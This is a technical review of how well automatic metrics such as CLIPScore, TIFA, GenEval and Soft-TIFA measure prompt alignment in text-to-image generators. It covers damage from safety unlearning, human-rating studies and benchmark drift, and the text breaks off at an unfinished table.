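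Many safety methods retrain only the text encoder, as Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The training data are pairs of an unsafe prompt and a harmless counterpart. Training moves the unsafe prompt's embedding toward the place where the original encoder put the harmless one. To hold ordinary prompts in place, it also minimizes:

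1 − average of cos(new embedding, original embedding)

Any of these changes can affect unrelated images, so developers check for side effects. Yousaf and colleagues list how 12 safety methods were evaluated. Eleven evaluations used CLIPScore, eleven used FID, nine used COCO captions, and only one included a human study.

### Eight safety methods and 25,829 questions

In a study published in July 2026, Yousaf and colleagues tested eight existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used the question-based metric TIFA, which has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, and computed CLIPScore on 10,000 images made from COCO captions. The last column of the table shows how often, on average, prompts designed to elicit sexual images succeeded.

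| Model | CLIPScore | TIFA | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| SAGE (Yousaf and colleagues) | 26.4 | 75.4 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
| SLD | 25.5 | 73.9 | 59.8% |
| DES | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 24.6 | 69.9 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 23.8 | 62.6 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 22.4 | 60.7 | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 22.3 | 60.1 | 38.1% |

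DES, which retrains the text encoder, nearly eliminated unsafe images. Its FID was better than the original model's, and its CLIPScore was only 1 point lower. But its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points, with a drop of 1.2 points on questions about spatial relations and 13.4 points on questions about food, according to the study's appendix (13.0 in the main table).

Yousaf and colleagues then computed CLIPScore for each category of TIFA prompts, using DES's images. It was near 0.30 in every category, including food, so it didn't single out the worst-damaged one. The tuning may still have lowered the score, but the comparison has no figures for the original model. Food prompts, for example, might have scored 0.32 before the tuning.

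CLIPScore does better in the study's table than the title suggests. It ranks the ten models in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between SLD and DES. It detected the damage, and the mistake was to treat a 1-point drop as negligible. If single scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, a 1-point difference on 10,000 images per model is about 24 standard errors from zero. One point is also roughly the full range of scores across Koo and colleagues' nine arena generators.

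CLIPScore rated some individual images that the tuned model got wrong above the original model's correct ones. In examples shown by Yousaf and colleagues, the tuned model left out a bird's yellow beak or drew vases in the wrong colors and number. They selected these examples, so the pictures don't show how often this happens.

### Prompts that crowd together

Yousaf and colleagues blame the lost detail on what they call semantic collapse in the text encoder. One of their two measures of it is spread, the average squared distance of the prompts' embeddings from their mean. Spread fell to 0.80 of its original value after DES's tuning and to about 0.72 after AdvUnlearn's, so the embeddings had moved closer together.

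The other measure is how well each prompt keeps its nearest neighbors. It divides the number of neighbors a prompt has both before and after tuning by the number of distinct neighbors across the two sets. If a prompt keeps three of its five nearest neighbors, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. DES averaged 0.52. Before tuning, "Three golden retrievers" might be nearest to "Three dogs" and far from any prompt about cats, and tuning can bring the cat prompts closer. Given a less distinct embedding of "Three golden retrievers", a generator may still draw golden retrievers but draw the wrong number, which would lower CLIPScore only slightly.

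The TIFA categories whose prompts crowded together most under DES also lost the most points (a correlation of −0.86), and food was the most crowded. With so few categories, the correlation could have other explanations. A better test is the researchers' own method, SAGE, which adds two penalties to DES's training. Penalizing lost spread raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, and penalizing disturbed neighborhoods raised it to 76.0. Using both gave 75.4, with unsafe images still at 1.2%.

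This explanation fits methods that retrain the text encoder. MACE also lost 13.7 points on TIFA, but it edits the image network's weights instead, so its damage probably has another cause.

### Repeated edits that lost cultural detail

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found a much larger gap between CLIPScore and human judgment, this time in image editing. The study covered China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Five editing models changed generated pictures to represent, for example, traditional clothing in Korea. Each model repeated the edit five times, working on its own previous output.

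Seventeen experts, each judging only their own country, rated the images from 1 to 5 for quality and for cultural representation. The average of the two ratings fell by 44.2% over the five edits, while CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2. The five models' average CLIPScores were all between 3.1 and 3.4, and the correlation between CLIPScore and the human ratings was 0.42.

The CLIPScore values are hard to interpret. The original CLIPScore can't exceed 2.5, and a table elsewhere in the same study gives values of about 1.9 to 2.05, with an average rise of 0.7%. But the score did not fall on either scale.

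When Qwen-Image's editor worked on Nigerian images, CLIPScore rose by 5.1% while the human rating fell by 66.1%. Stable Diffusion 3.5's human rating barely fell over the five edits, but its CLIPScore dropped slightly in five of the six countries. A developer choosing between the two editors by the change in CLIPScore would have picked the wrong one.

Some of the 44.2% is unrelated to alignment, because half of the human rating is image quality. The Aesthetic Score, which ignores the prompt, had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings, so much of what the experts disliked was probably visible deterioration. CLIPScore was not designed to measure that, so an unchanged CLIPScore is poor evidence that an edited image is as good as the original.

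### When an unchanged score is evidence

An unchanged score shows that tuning did no damage only if damage would have changed the score. Suppose a tuned model has a 50% chance of being damaged, and an undamaged model gives an unchanged score 95% of the time. If a damaged model also gives one 80% of the time, an unchanged score raises the probability that the model is undamaged from 50% to only 54%. If a damaged model does so only 5% of the time, the probability rises to 95%. Publications seldom report how often damaged models give unchanged scores, so it is usually unclear how strong this evidence is.

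Researchers could estimate how much damage it takes to move the average score by testing models they have damaged on purpose. The easiest version needs no retraining. They could have the original generator draw two apples and score the image against the prompt "three apples", or draw a blue cube and a red ball and score the image against a prompt with the colors swapped. They could then mix 5%, 10% or 20% of such images into a normal set and see when the average moves for each kind of error.

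Whether the score detects damage from tuning would depend heavily on the kind of error. Suppose tuning spoils 20% of a model's images. If each spoiled image lacks an object and loses 4 points, the average falls by 0.8. If each has swapped colors and loses 0.2 points, the average falls by 0.04. With 10,000 images per model, the drop from missing objects is about 19 standard errors, while the drop from swapped colors is about one, which looks like no change.

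In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) still use CLIP score on current generators as evidence that their safety method does not harm image quality. They calculate a "safe" direction in a language model's internal representations, translate it for a generator, and add it to the generator's encoding of every prompt. One version of the method reduced the share of test prompts for which FLUX.1-schnell produced unsafe images from 30.7% to 3.8%. They conclude in the abstract, based on CLIP score and FID, that "safety improvements do not come at the expense of generation quality".

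In their own tests of nine versions on each of four generators, CLIP score fell in all 36 cases. On FLUX.1-schnell, it dropped from 0.319 to between 0.289 and 0.312.

Poppi and colleagues came close to testing a deliberately damaged model when they added a random direction instead of the safe one. CLIP score fell by 0.053 on Qwen-Image but by only 0.003 on FLUX.1-dev. Either FLUX.1-dev tolerated the disturbance or its images got worse in ways that CLIP couldn't detect. A question-based test of the same images could have shown which.

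Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026) are more open about what their method loses in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*. Their model scored 30.27, against 31.34 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They call this "acceptable semantic fidelity" but acknowledge a trade-off. DES's score fell by about as much, and DES also lost 4.7 points on TIFA. The two studies had different setups, so the similar drop is a reason to test the unlearned model further, not proof of similar damage.

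### What an unchanged score rules out

CLIP score does fall when a model breaks. Wu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one after another. With three of the older methods they tested, the edited model produced black images or noise, and its CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 26.5 to between 13 and 16. An unchanged COCO score therefore rules out this kind of collapse and makes it unlikely that the model now leaves out the main subject of many prompts.

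*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which provides something closer to a graded series of damaged models. It reports CLIP score on harmless prompts and uses GenEval to measure how often an image contained both of two requested objects. The table shows the original and seven of the altered models.

| Model | CLIP score | Both objects present |
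|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.247 | 35.1% |
| SPM | 0.243 | 32.3% |
| UCE | 0.241 | 26.8% |
| ACE | 0.236 | 34.3% |
| ESD | 0.221 | 24.0% |
| ADV | 0.189 | 19.9% |
| Scissorhands | 0.163 | 0.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0.140 | 0.3% |

CLIP score was clearly low for the models at the bottom, which had nearly stopped following prompts, but it was unreliable near the top. UCE lost only 2.4% of its CLIP score but almost a quarter of its success with two objects. ACE had a lower CLIP score than UCE but lost hardly any of its success with two objects. Some of the mismatch may come from the prompts, which differ between the two columns.

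CLIP score can miss damage to a model when the prompts don't test for it. In Wu and colleagues' test, a model altered with a method called Sculpting Memory scored 25.3 on COCO captions, close to the original model's score. But a vision-language model could name the celebrities that the method was supposed to preserve in only 0.3% of the altered model's images, compared with 70.6% of the original's. The COCO score barely changed because COCO captions rarely name famous people. When Wu and colleagues used prompts that named those celebrities, CLIP score fell from 31.7 to 17.3.

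## A test in which CLIPScore matched newer metrics

Most tests so far count against CLIPScore, at least for comparing good generators. The strongest result in its favor comes from a narrower test in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected images that got the same prompt wrong to different degrees and checked whether each metric gave lower scores to images with more errors. CLIPScore did about as well as some metrics that need roughly a million times as much computation.

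### One prompt and many wrong images

Their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, consists of 165 semantic error graphs. Each graph has one prompt and between 4 and 76 images, which the researchers grouped by error. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt posing with some fruit, one group shows everything correctly. Arrows lead from it to a group with a blue shirt and a group without fruit, and from each of those to a group with both errors.

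The benchmark tests metrics only along these arrows. It never compares the blue shirt with the missing fruit, because people could reasonably disagree about which error is worse.

The graphs come in three kinds:

- **Invented errors:** the researchers listed possible errors in advance and generated images to show each one.
- **Photographs:** they grouped similar stock photos by their differences and wrote a prompt that fit one group.
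- **Real errors:** they generated many images from one prompt and sorted the mistakes that the generator happened to make.

The test has about 2,800 images, which allow 93,000 comparisons. About 5% are photographs, and the rest come from DALL·E and Stable Diffusion models, up to SDXL. Three annotators checked every graph.

### The two tests on six images

Suppose a graph has two images at each of three error levels. These invented scores come from CLIPScore and from a metric based on four yes/no questions (is there a boy, is his shirt green, is there fruit, is he posing?).

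| Errors | CLIPScore (cosine) | Question-based score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.31 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Blue shirt | 0.32, 0.29 | 0.75, 1.00 |
| Blue shirt, no fruit | 0.27, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Each metric makes one mistake. CLIPScore scores an image with a blue shirt (0.32) above a correct image (0.31), and the other metric gives an image with a blue shirt a perfect score.

The ordering test computes the Spearman correlation between the number of errors and the score, with the sign reversed so that 1 is best. CLIPScore gets 0.84 here and the question-based metric gets 0.90. Even without its mistake, CLIPScore would get only 0.96, because it gives different scores to images with the same number of errors, which lowers the correlation.

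The separation test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the scores at two neighboring error levels. The statistic is the largest difference, over all cutoffs, between the shares of images at each level that score at or below the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.29, half of the blue-shirt images and none of the correct ones score at or below the cutoff, so the statistic is 0.5. A cutoff of 0.27 completely separates the one-error images from the two-error images, so the statistic for that pair is 1. CLIPScore and the question-based metric both average 0.75 over the two comparisons.

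### CLIPScore's results

Saxon and colleagues tested 19 versions of six metrics. ALIGNScore is computed like CLIPScore but uses Google's ALIGN model. They ran TIFA and DSG with seven question-answering setups each, including GPT-4V and InstructBLIP, a member of the BLIP family. LLMScore uses a language model to compare a description of the image with the prompt, and VIEScore uses a vision-language model to grade the image. The table gives the results of both tests as percentages for eight of the versions.

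| Metric | Order, all graphs | Order, invented errors | Order, photographs | Order, real errors | Separation, all graphs | Separation, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 75.0 | 58.0 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| ALIGNScore | 73.9 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 62.6 | 92.8 | 87.9 |
| TIFA, InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 80.2 | 65.1 | 71.6 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| TIFA, GPT-4V | 77.9 | 83.6 | 61.6 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 73.7 |
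| DSG, InstructBLIP | 79.0 | 85.1 | 70.7 | 62.0 | 84.2 | 71.9 |
| DSG, GPT-4V | 79.6 | 82.6 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 84.2 | 76.6 |
| LLMScore, overall | 57.7 | 61.6 | 44.4 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| VIEScore, LLaVA-1.5 | 37.8 | 42.5 | 22.4 | 33.2 | 51.8 | 50.7 |

Saxon and colleagues conclude that the newer metrics did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on real errors. On the graphs of real errors, CLIPScore ranked fifth of 19 at ordering and first at separation. This subset is the closest to practice because it contains mistakes that generators actually make.

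However, CLIPScore trailed DSG with InstructBLIP by 10 points at ordering invented errors, and 13 of the 19 versions ordered the photographs better than it did.

The result on real errors also rests on few prompts, since the subset averages imply that only about 28 of the 165 graphs contain them. If the scores of individual graphs have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 28 graphs has a standard error of about 6 points. DSG with GPT-4V led CLIPScore by 3.7 points, which could be chance, but a test this small could also miss a true lead of several points.

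### What each test favors

Saxon and colleagues point out that the ordering test puts CLIPScore at a disadvantage because its scores almost never tie, as in the six-image example. They therefore find CLIPScore's good result more striking.

The separation test has the opposite bias, which the paper doesn't discuss. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic ignores direction, so a metric that gave higher scores to the worse images would do just as well. The statistic also tends to be large when groups are small. With three images at each level, a metric that assigned random numbers would average about 57%, while one that gave every image the same score would get 0. The benchmark has about 3.4 images per level, so part of CLIPScore's 90% comes from having many distinct scores.

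A third measure divides the average drop in score from one error level to the next by the standard deviation of the metric's scores across all images and prompts. CLIPScore's drop was 0.90 standard deviations, compared with 1.10 for DSG with GPT-4V. CLIPScore separated the levels within a prompt well, but its drops were smaller than DSG's relative to its overall spread. This would happen if much of that spread came from differences between prompts.

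### Why the same score fails on leaderboards

CLIPScore may have done well because the test compared images made from the same prompt, which removes the variation between prompts. That variation hurts CLIPScore whenever a test mixes prompts, as the correlations of Kasaei and colleagues did. Gecko, a benchmark from Google, supports the claim that mixing prompts hurts CLIPScore.

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 human answers about images from four generators. There were 2,000 prompts, half resampled from existing collections and half written to cover specific skills. Raters judged the images in four ways:

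- a grade from 1 to 5
- a mark on each word of the prompt that the image got right or wrong
- answers to a list of questions
- a choice between two images side by side

The table gives the Spearman correlation with the 1-to-5 grades and the share of side-by-side choices that each metric predicted.

| Metric | Grades, resampled prompts | Choices, resampled prompts | Grades, skill prompts | Choices, skill prompts |
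|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 54.4% | 0.18 | 67.2% |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 41.7% | 0.32 | 53.2% |
| DSG | 0.47 | 49.6% | 0.45 | 58.1% |
| VQAScore, Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 73.1% | 0.57 | 76.5% |
| Gecko, Gemini Flash | 0.58 | 72.2% | 0.59 | 78.8% |

CLIP was far worse than TIFA and DSG at predicting grades but better than both at choosing between two images generated from the same prompt. This is probably partly because TIFA and DSG often give both images the same score. CLIP did worse on both tasks than VQAScore and the Gecko metric, which is based on a model's confidence in its answers to questions about each important word in the prompt.

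The prompts and rating method also affected which generator ranked last. On the resampled prompts, Google's Imagen ranked last by the 1-to-5 grades, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked last by the question lists.

Variation between prompts can't be the whole explanation, because leaderboards usually give every generator the same prompts, which mostly cancels it out. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* describes a different problem in an appendix, using a toy example with two generators and three prompts. Generator A is much better than B on the first prompt and barely worse on the other two. A metric gives A scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and gives B 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8. It picks the right image for every prompt but ranks the generators wrongly, with an average of 0.55 for B and 0.1 for A, because the size of its score differences doesn't match the size of the differences in alignment.

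On Gecko's most reliable prompts, people found five significant differences among the four generators. CLIP got two of them backward, and no other metric in the test reversed any. CLIP put Stable Diffusion 1.5 above Google's Imagen and SDXL above Google's Muse. Both errors favor generators that use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, which may have raised their scores.

T2IScoreScore removes that advantage from its graphs of real errors. The images in each graph come from one generator's attempts at one prompt, so no image gains from a different training method or style. Nobody has tested how much this contributed to CLIPScore's good result.

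The errors in the graphs are probably also larger than those that separate two strong generators today. The images come from older models, and the errors include missing objects, which a similarity score detects fairly well. But Saxon and colleagues don't report scores by type of error, so their data can't confirm this. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) does show that CLIPScore is less reliable when the gap between generators is small. Even with 1,000 prompts, its ranking of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, another generator, changed with the random seed, while its ranking of SDXL was stable.

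### The judges of 2025 and 2026

The newest evaluator model in the published T2IScoreScore results is GPT-4V, and VIEScore, the only metric tested that had a model grade images directly, used the much weaker LLaVA-1.5. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) cites an earlier finding that LLaVA's correlation with human judgment was 90% worse than GPT-4V's. VIEScore's poor result is therefore weak evidence about how newer judges would perform.

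A similar test with newer images gave a different result. In *CROC*, Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as a white sheep and a blue sheep, and generated images for each with FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. A good metric should score the image that matches a given prompt higher. Their human-checked set covers eight categories that are hard for generators, including counting, body parts and negation. Fewer than half of 56,000 images passed the check.

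On that set, CLIPScore, ALIGNScore, BLIP-2's ITM score and two other metrics each averaged at most 70% accuracy in picking the right image, while VQAScore and Leiter and colleagues' own metric averaged at least 85%. CLIPScore's accuracy fell below 80% in 81% of the category tests, compared with 35% for VQAScore and none for a version of VQAScore that uses GPT-4o.

This comparison also keeps the prompt fixed, so removing the variation between prompts isn't enough to make CLIPScore competitive. Its accuracy also depends on the kind of error. On Leiter and colleagues' larger, automatically built set, CLIPScore chose the right image about 83% of the time when the whole setting differed, such as a sheep in a field or in a city, and about 73% when only one property differed. VQAScore was right 97% and 86% of the time. Many prompts in this set exceeded CLIPScore's 77-token limit, which put it at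 some disadvantage, but the human-checked prompts were short.

On Wang and colleagues' long prompts, too, people ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image second of 13 generators. VQAScore ranked it third, CLIPScore ninth, and the BLIP-2 score 12th.

### Newer metrics that disagree with each other

The newer metrics still don't provide a common standard. In *JoLT* (August 2026), Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues presented a method for generating large, densely detailed images with FLUX.2. They scored 1,600 images with nine alignment metrics and measured how similarly each pair of metrics ranked the images.

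| Metrics compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Two versions of DSG | 0.88 |
| Two versions of CLIPScore (ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14) | 0.61 |
| Any two metrics from different families | At most 0.48 |
| Average of all pairs | 0.245 |

DSG, VQAScore and TIT-Score disagreed even though they all used the same vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, so a metric's scores depend heavily on how it uses its model. Even the two versions of CLIPScore ranked the images quite differently. All the images came from variations on one generator, which probably lowered the correlations, because metrics agree less when the differences in quality are small.

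Koroglu and colleagues also subtracted each prompt's average score, which removes the variation between prompts. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.245 to 0.249. The metrics disagreed about which image for the same prompt was better, a comparison CLIPScore did well on in T2IScoreScore.

Agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee that they match human judgment. Eight of the nine metrics, including both versions of CLIPScore, gave JoLT the lowest average of the four methods compared. The ninth, LMM4LMM, scores the image as a whole and put JoLT a close second. Asked which image matched the prompt better, people preferred JoLT's in 69% of comparisons with one competing method and 68% with another, and had no clear preference between JoLT and the third. Koroglu and colleagues suggest that JoLT's added detail crowds the objects named in the prompt and makes separate checks for each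 one fail.

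## GenEval and the benchmarks that replaced similarity scores

Many of the earlier comparisons in this report used GenEval to show that CLIP score had missed a difference between two generators. GenEval checks each part of a prompt separately instead of comparing embeddings, and developers have widely reported its scores since 2023. But an audit in December 2025 found that GenEval no longer measured strong generators well either. There were two causes, and one of them also affects CLIP and BLIP scores.

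### How GenEval checks an image

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, filled templates with random objects, colors, numbers and positions to make 553 prompts for six tasks.

| Task | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a dining table |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a bird and a skateboard |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of two backpacks |
| Colors | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle |
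| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave |

An object detector that learned from COCO photographs outlines the objects in each generated image. The prompts use only the 80 kinds of object that the detector knows. Simple rules check the rest:

- **Counting:** the number of detected objects must match the prompt. The detector must be at least 90% confident in each one, against 30% in the other tasks, because it otherwise reports too many copies.
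- **Position:** an object counts as being to the right of another if its center is further right by more than a tenth of the two objects' combined width. The other directions work the same way.
- **Color:** the program crops the image to the object and turns the background gray. CLIP ViT-L/14 then picks the closest of ten color names.

An image passes only if everything is right, and a generator's score is its average pass rate over the six tasks.

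GenEval uses CLIP only to name colors, which CLIP does fairly well when it sees the object by itself. When CLIP got the whole image in the attribute binding task, its color judgments agreed with people's no better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the object was cropped and its background replaced with gray, which removed the other colors, kappa rose to 0.49, compared with 0.65 between two people.

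### GenEval against CLIPScore in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues collected five people's answers about each of 1,200 images. The images came from two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd's IF-XL, and from a search for real pictures in LAION-5B. To compare CLIPScore with GenEval's pass-or-fail results, they chose the CLIPScore cutoff for each task that agreed best with people's answers. They tried four versions of CLIP and used the best one.

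| Task | GenEval | CLIPScore | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 83% | 80% | 88% |
| Single object | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Two objects | 80% | 83% | 87% |
| Colors | 81% | 83% | 85% |
| Counting | 82% | 73% | 90% |
| Position | 82% | 68% | 80% |
| Attribute binding | 80% | 73% | 85% |

On the 860 images where all five human raters agreed, GenEval matched their judgment 91% of the time and CLIPScore 87%. CLIPScore agreed with them slightly more often than GenEval when the prompt only required certain objects or a color, but much less often on counting, position and attribute binding.

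Developers usually compare averages, though, and CLIPScore did worse on those. The average CLIPScores were 36.7 for SDXL, 36.5 for IF-XL and 36.2 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, while their GenEval scores were 0.55, 0.61 and 0.50. IF-XL drew the right number of objects in 66% of the counting images and SDXL in 39%, even though SDXL had the higher CLIPScore. People judged 72% of IF-XL's images correct and 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's, but their CLIPScores differed by only 0.3 points.

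With a small prompt set, CLIPScore's ranking of generators agrees with GenEval's only slightly more often than expected by chance. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* used CLIPScore to rank eight generators on ten random draws of 20 GenEval prompts each. On average, CLIPScore ordered about 54% of the pairs of generators as the full GenEval benchmark did (a Kendall's tau of 0.08). VQAScore ordered about 76% the same way. These figures measure agreement with GenEval, not with human judgments.

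### The audit of December 2025

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports human judgments of images that eight generators made from GenEval's prompts. Six of the generators also made images from versions of the prompts that a language model had expanded with more detail. Three people judged each image against the original prompt, giving 23,226 annotations in total.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Human score, rewritten prompts |
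|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human judgments for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this growing disagreement benchmark drift. Papers often report improvements of only 2 or 3 points.

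GenEval's ranking was affected less than its scores, and it ordered 25 of the 28 pairs of generators as people did. Its clearest mistake was putting Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 3.4 points below BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, when people put it 5.4 points above. It also put Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 6.7 points ahead of FLUX.1-dev, while people put it 3.9 points ahead.

### A judge that rejects correct images

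GenEval's detector makes mistakes on images that differ from COCO's photographs. For the prompt "a dining table", it recognized the table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labeled BAGEL's a bench. In another BAGEL image, the detector labeled a toothbrush a bird, although the toothbrush was correctly placed above a bus. The position rules also cause errors. A correct image of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the two objects overlap in the picture.

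The growing gap doesn't prove that the detector became less accurate, though. A judge with a constant error rate also falls further behind as generators improve, because there are more correct images for it to reject and fewer wrong ones for it to accept. Suppose the judge is wrong about 17% of correct images and 17% of incorrect ones, in line with GenEval's 83% agreement in 2023. If people judge a share h of the images correct, it reports:

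0.83 × h + 0.17 × (1 − h)

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, where h is 0.425, a constant error rate would give a GenEval score of 45.1, and the actual score was 44.8. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, where h is 0.931, it would give 78.4, and the actual score was 75.4. A constant error rate would therefore account for about 15 of the 17.7 points between Gemini's h and its GenEval score.

The evidence for real drift is better for VQAScore. Kamath and colleagues computed it with three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version separated correct from incorrect images well for generators released before it, and less well for later ones. Their measure was AUROC, the same as the ROC-AUC in the LogicVal test, which doesn't depend on how many images are correct. The newer generators may also make subtler mistakes, which would lower the AUROC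 of any judge.

### Prompts that have become too easy

GenEval's prompts had also become too easy. With rewritten prompts, human judges gave each of the four best generators a score between 94.8 and 96.7. Each score is based on 553 images and has a standard error of about 1 point, so even human judges can't reliably rank the four on these prompts. GenEval's own scores for the same images were between 79.6 and 87.2, which made the generators appear to have more room to improve than they did.

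Developers can also train for a fixed benchmark. The technical report *i1* (2026), which presents an open generator of the same name, warns that many developers fine-tune on the BLIP3o-60K dataset, which raises scores on GenEval but not on other benchmarks. It reports a GenEval score of 0.90 for a version of BLIP3o-NEXT trained on GenEval by reinforcement learning, compared with 0.87 for Qwen-Image and 0.84 for GPT Image 1. On PRISM-Bench, a broader test of prompt following and appearance, the same version scores 57.5 and Qwen-Image scores 73.9. LAFITE similarly got its high CLIPScore by training on something close to the metric.

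CLIP and BLIP scores don't come with their own prompts, so researchers can replace easy COCO captions with harder ones. But harder prompts don't help if the judge can't detect the errors, and these scores also have that problem, as Long-CLIP's chance-level results on LogicVal show.

GenEval's detector errs by rejecting correct images, while CLIP often gives an incorrect image nearly the same score as a correct one. CLIP was already poor at counting and at matching attributes to objects in 2021, so its weakness doesn't come from new kinds of images. That weakness mattered less when generators often left out whole objects, an error CLIP detects fairly well.

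### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues' replacement has 800 prompts that combine 40 objects (half of them from outside COCO), 18 attributes, 9 relations and the numbers from two to seven. The researchers measure a prompt's complexity in atoms, the separate details an image must get right. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten. The benchmark has 100 prompts for each number of atoms from three to ten.

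People judged the images atom by atom. The best generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the prompts, because a prompt counts as right only if all its atoms are. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, without rewritten prompts, got 84.4% of the atoms right. If errors were independent and equally likely for every atom, it would get 60% of the three-atom prompts and 18% of the ten-atom prompts right. It got 58% and 4%, so the longest prompts were harder than their length alone would predict.

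Most of the remaining errors involve numbers and relations. Qwen-Image got objects right 99% of the time and attributes 86% of the time, but counts only 70% and positions only 60%. CLIPScore matched human judgments least well on position and was also weak on counting.

The harder prompts are less useful for comparing weak generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 2.5% of them right and SDXL got 4.3%, although human ratings of the two differed by 14 points on the old prompts.

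### Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2 comes with a metric called Soft-TIFA. TIFA's questions can miss parts of a complicated prompt, so Soft-TIFA uses templates to write exactly one question per atom. It then scores each question by the probability a vision-language model assigns to the right answer, instead of marking the answer right or wrong.

For the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", FLUX.1-dev drew the wrong number of both. The five other questions each got a probability of 0.99, and the two about numbers got almost 0. Soft-TIFA has two ways to combine them:

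- The **arithmetic mean** adds the seven probabilities and divides by seven, which gives 0.71. It estimates the share of atoms that are right.
- The **geometric mean** multiplies them and takes the seventh root, which gives 0.01. It estimates whether the whole image is right, because one very low probability pulls the result close to zero.

With Qwen3-VL as the vision-language model for all three methods, Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean had an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. Soft-TIFA also lost less accuracy on generators newer than the vision-language model. But with GPT-4o, VQAScore had a higher AUROC than Soft-TIFA, 91.2% compared with 90.6%.

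Soft-TIFA also makes errors. It gave recent generators 31.4% on verbs such as "chasing", while people gave them 65.0%. Its scores for whole prompts were too high for all eight generators, and the largest error was again on Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (44.6 against 31.0 from people). The method also relies on templated prompts. A prompt in ordinary language has no ready list of atoms, so someone would first have to write the questions.

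### Prompts that adjust to the generator

A benchmark could also use new prompts for each test. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* uses one vision-language model to write the prompts and to score the images with VQAScore. The model starts with a simple prompt and adds an object, attribute or relation at each step. After five steps the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.04, so most of the later prompts were too hard for any generator.

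An adaptive version makes the next prompt harder after a high score and easier after a low one. With 48 prompts per generator, about 30% of its scores were near zero, compared with 86% for the version that only gets harder. But each generator then gets different prompts, so the method has to give longer prompts more weight. With 20 prompts, the adaptive version agreed with GenEval's ranking somewhat less than the simpler version did (a tau of 0.56 against 0.63). GenEval's ranking has errors, so neither tau measures how well the method agrees with people.

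### Automatic checks still agree weakly with people

*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested detector-based metrics on six commercial generators, including GPT Image 1, Seedream 3.0 and Imagen 4.0 Ultra. The paper's own metric removes GenEval's limit of 80 object types. A language model lists the objects, attributes, numbers and positions in the prompt. A detector that accepts any object name then searches the image for those objects, using synonyms such as "seabird" for "albatross". A vision-language model reads the attributes from a crop of each object.

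Four people rated 500 images from 1 to 5. The table gives each metric's Pearson correlation with the average rating, first with the rating rounded to a whole number and then with it unrounded.

| Metric | Rounded ratings | Unrounded ratings |
|---|---|---|
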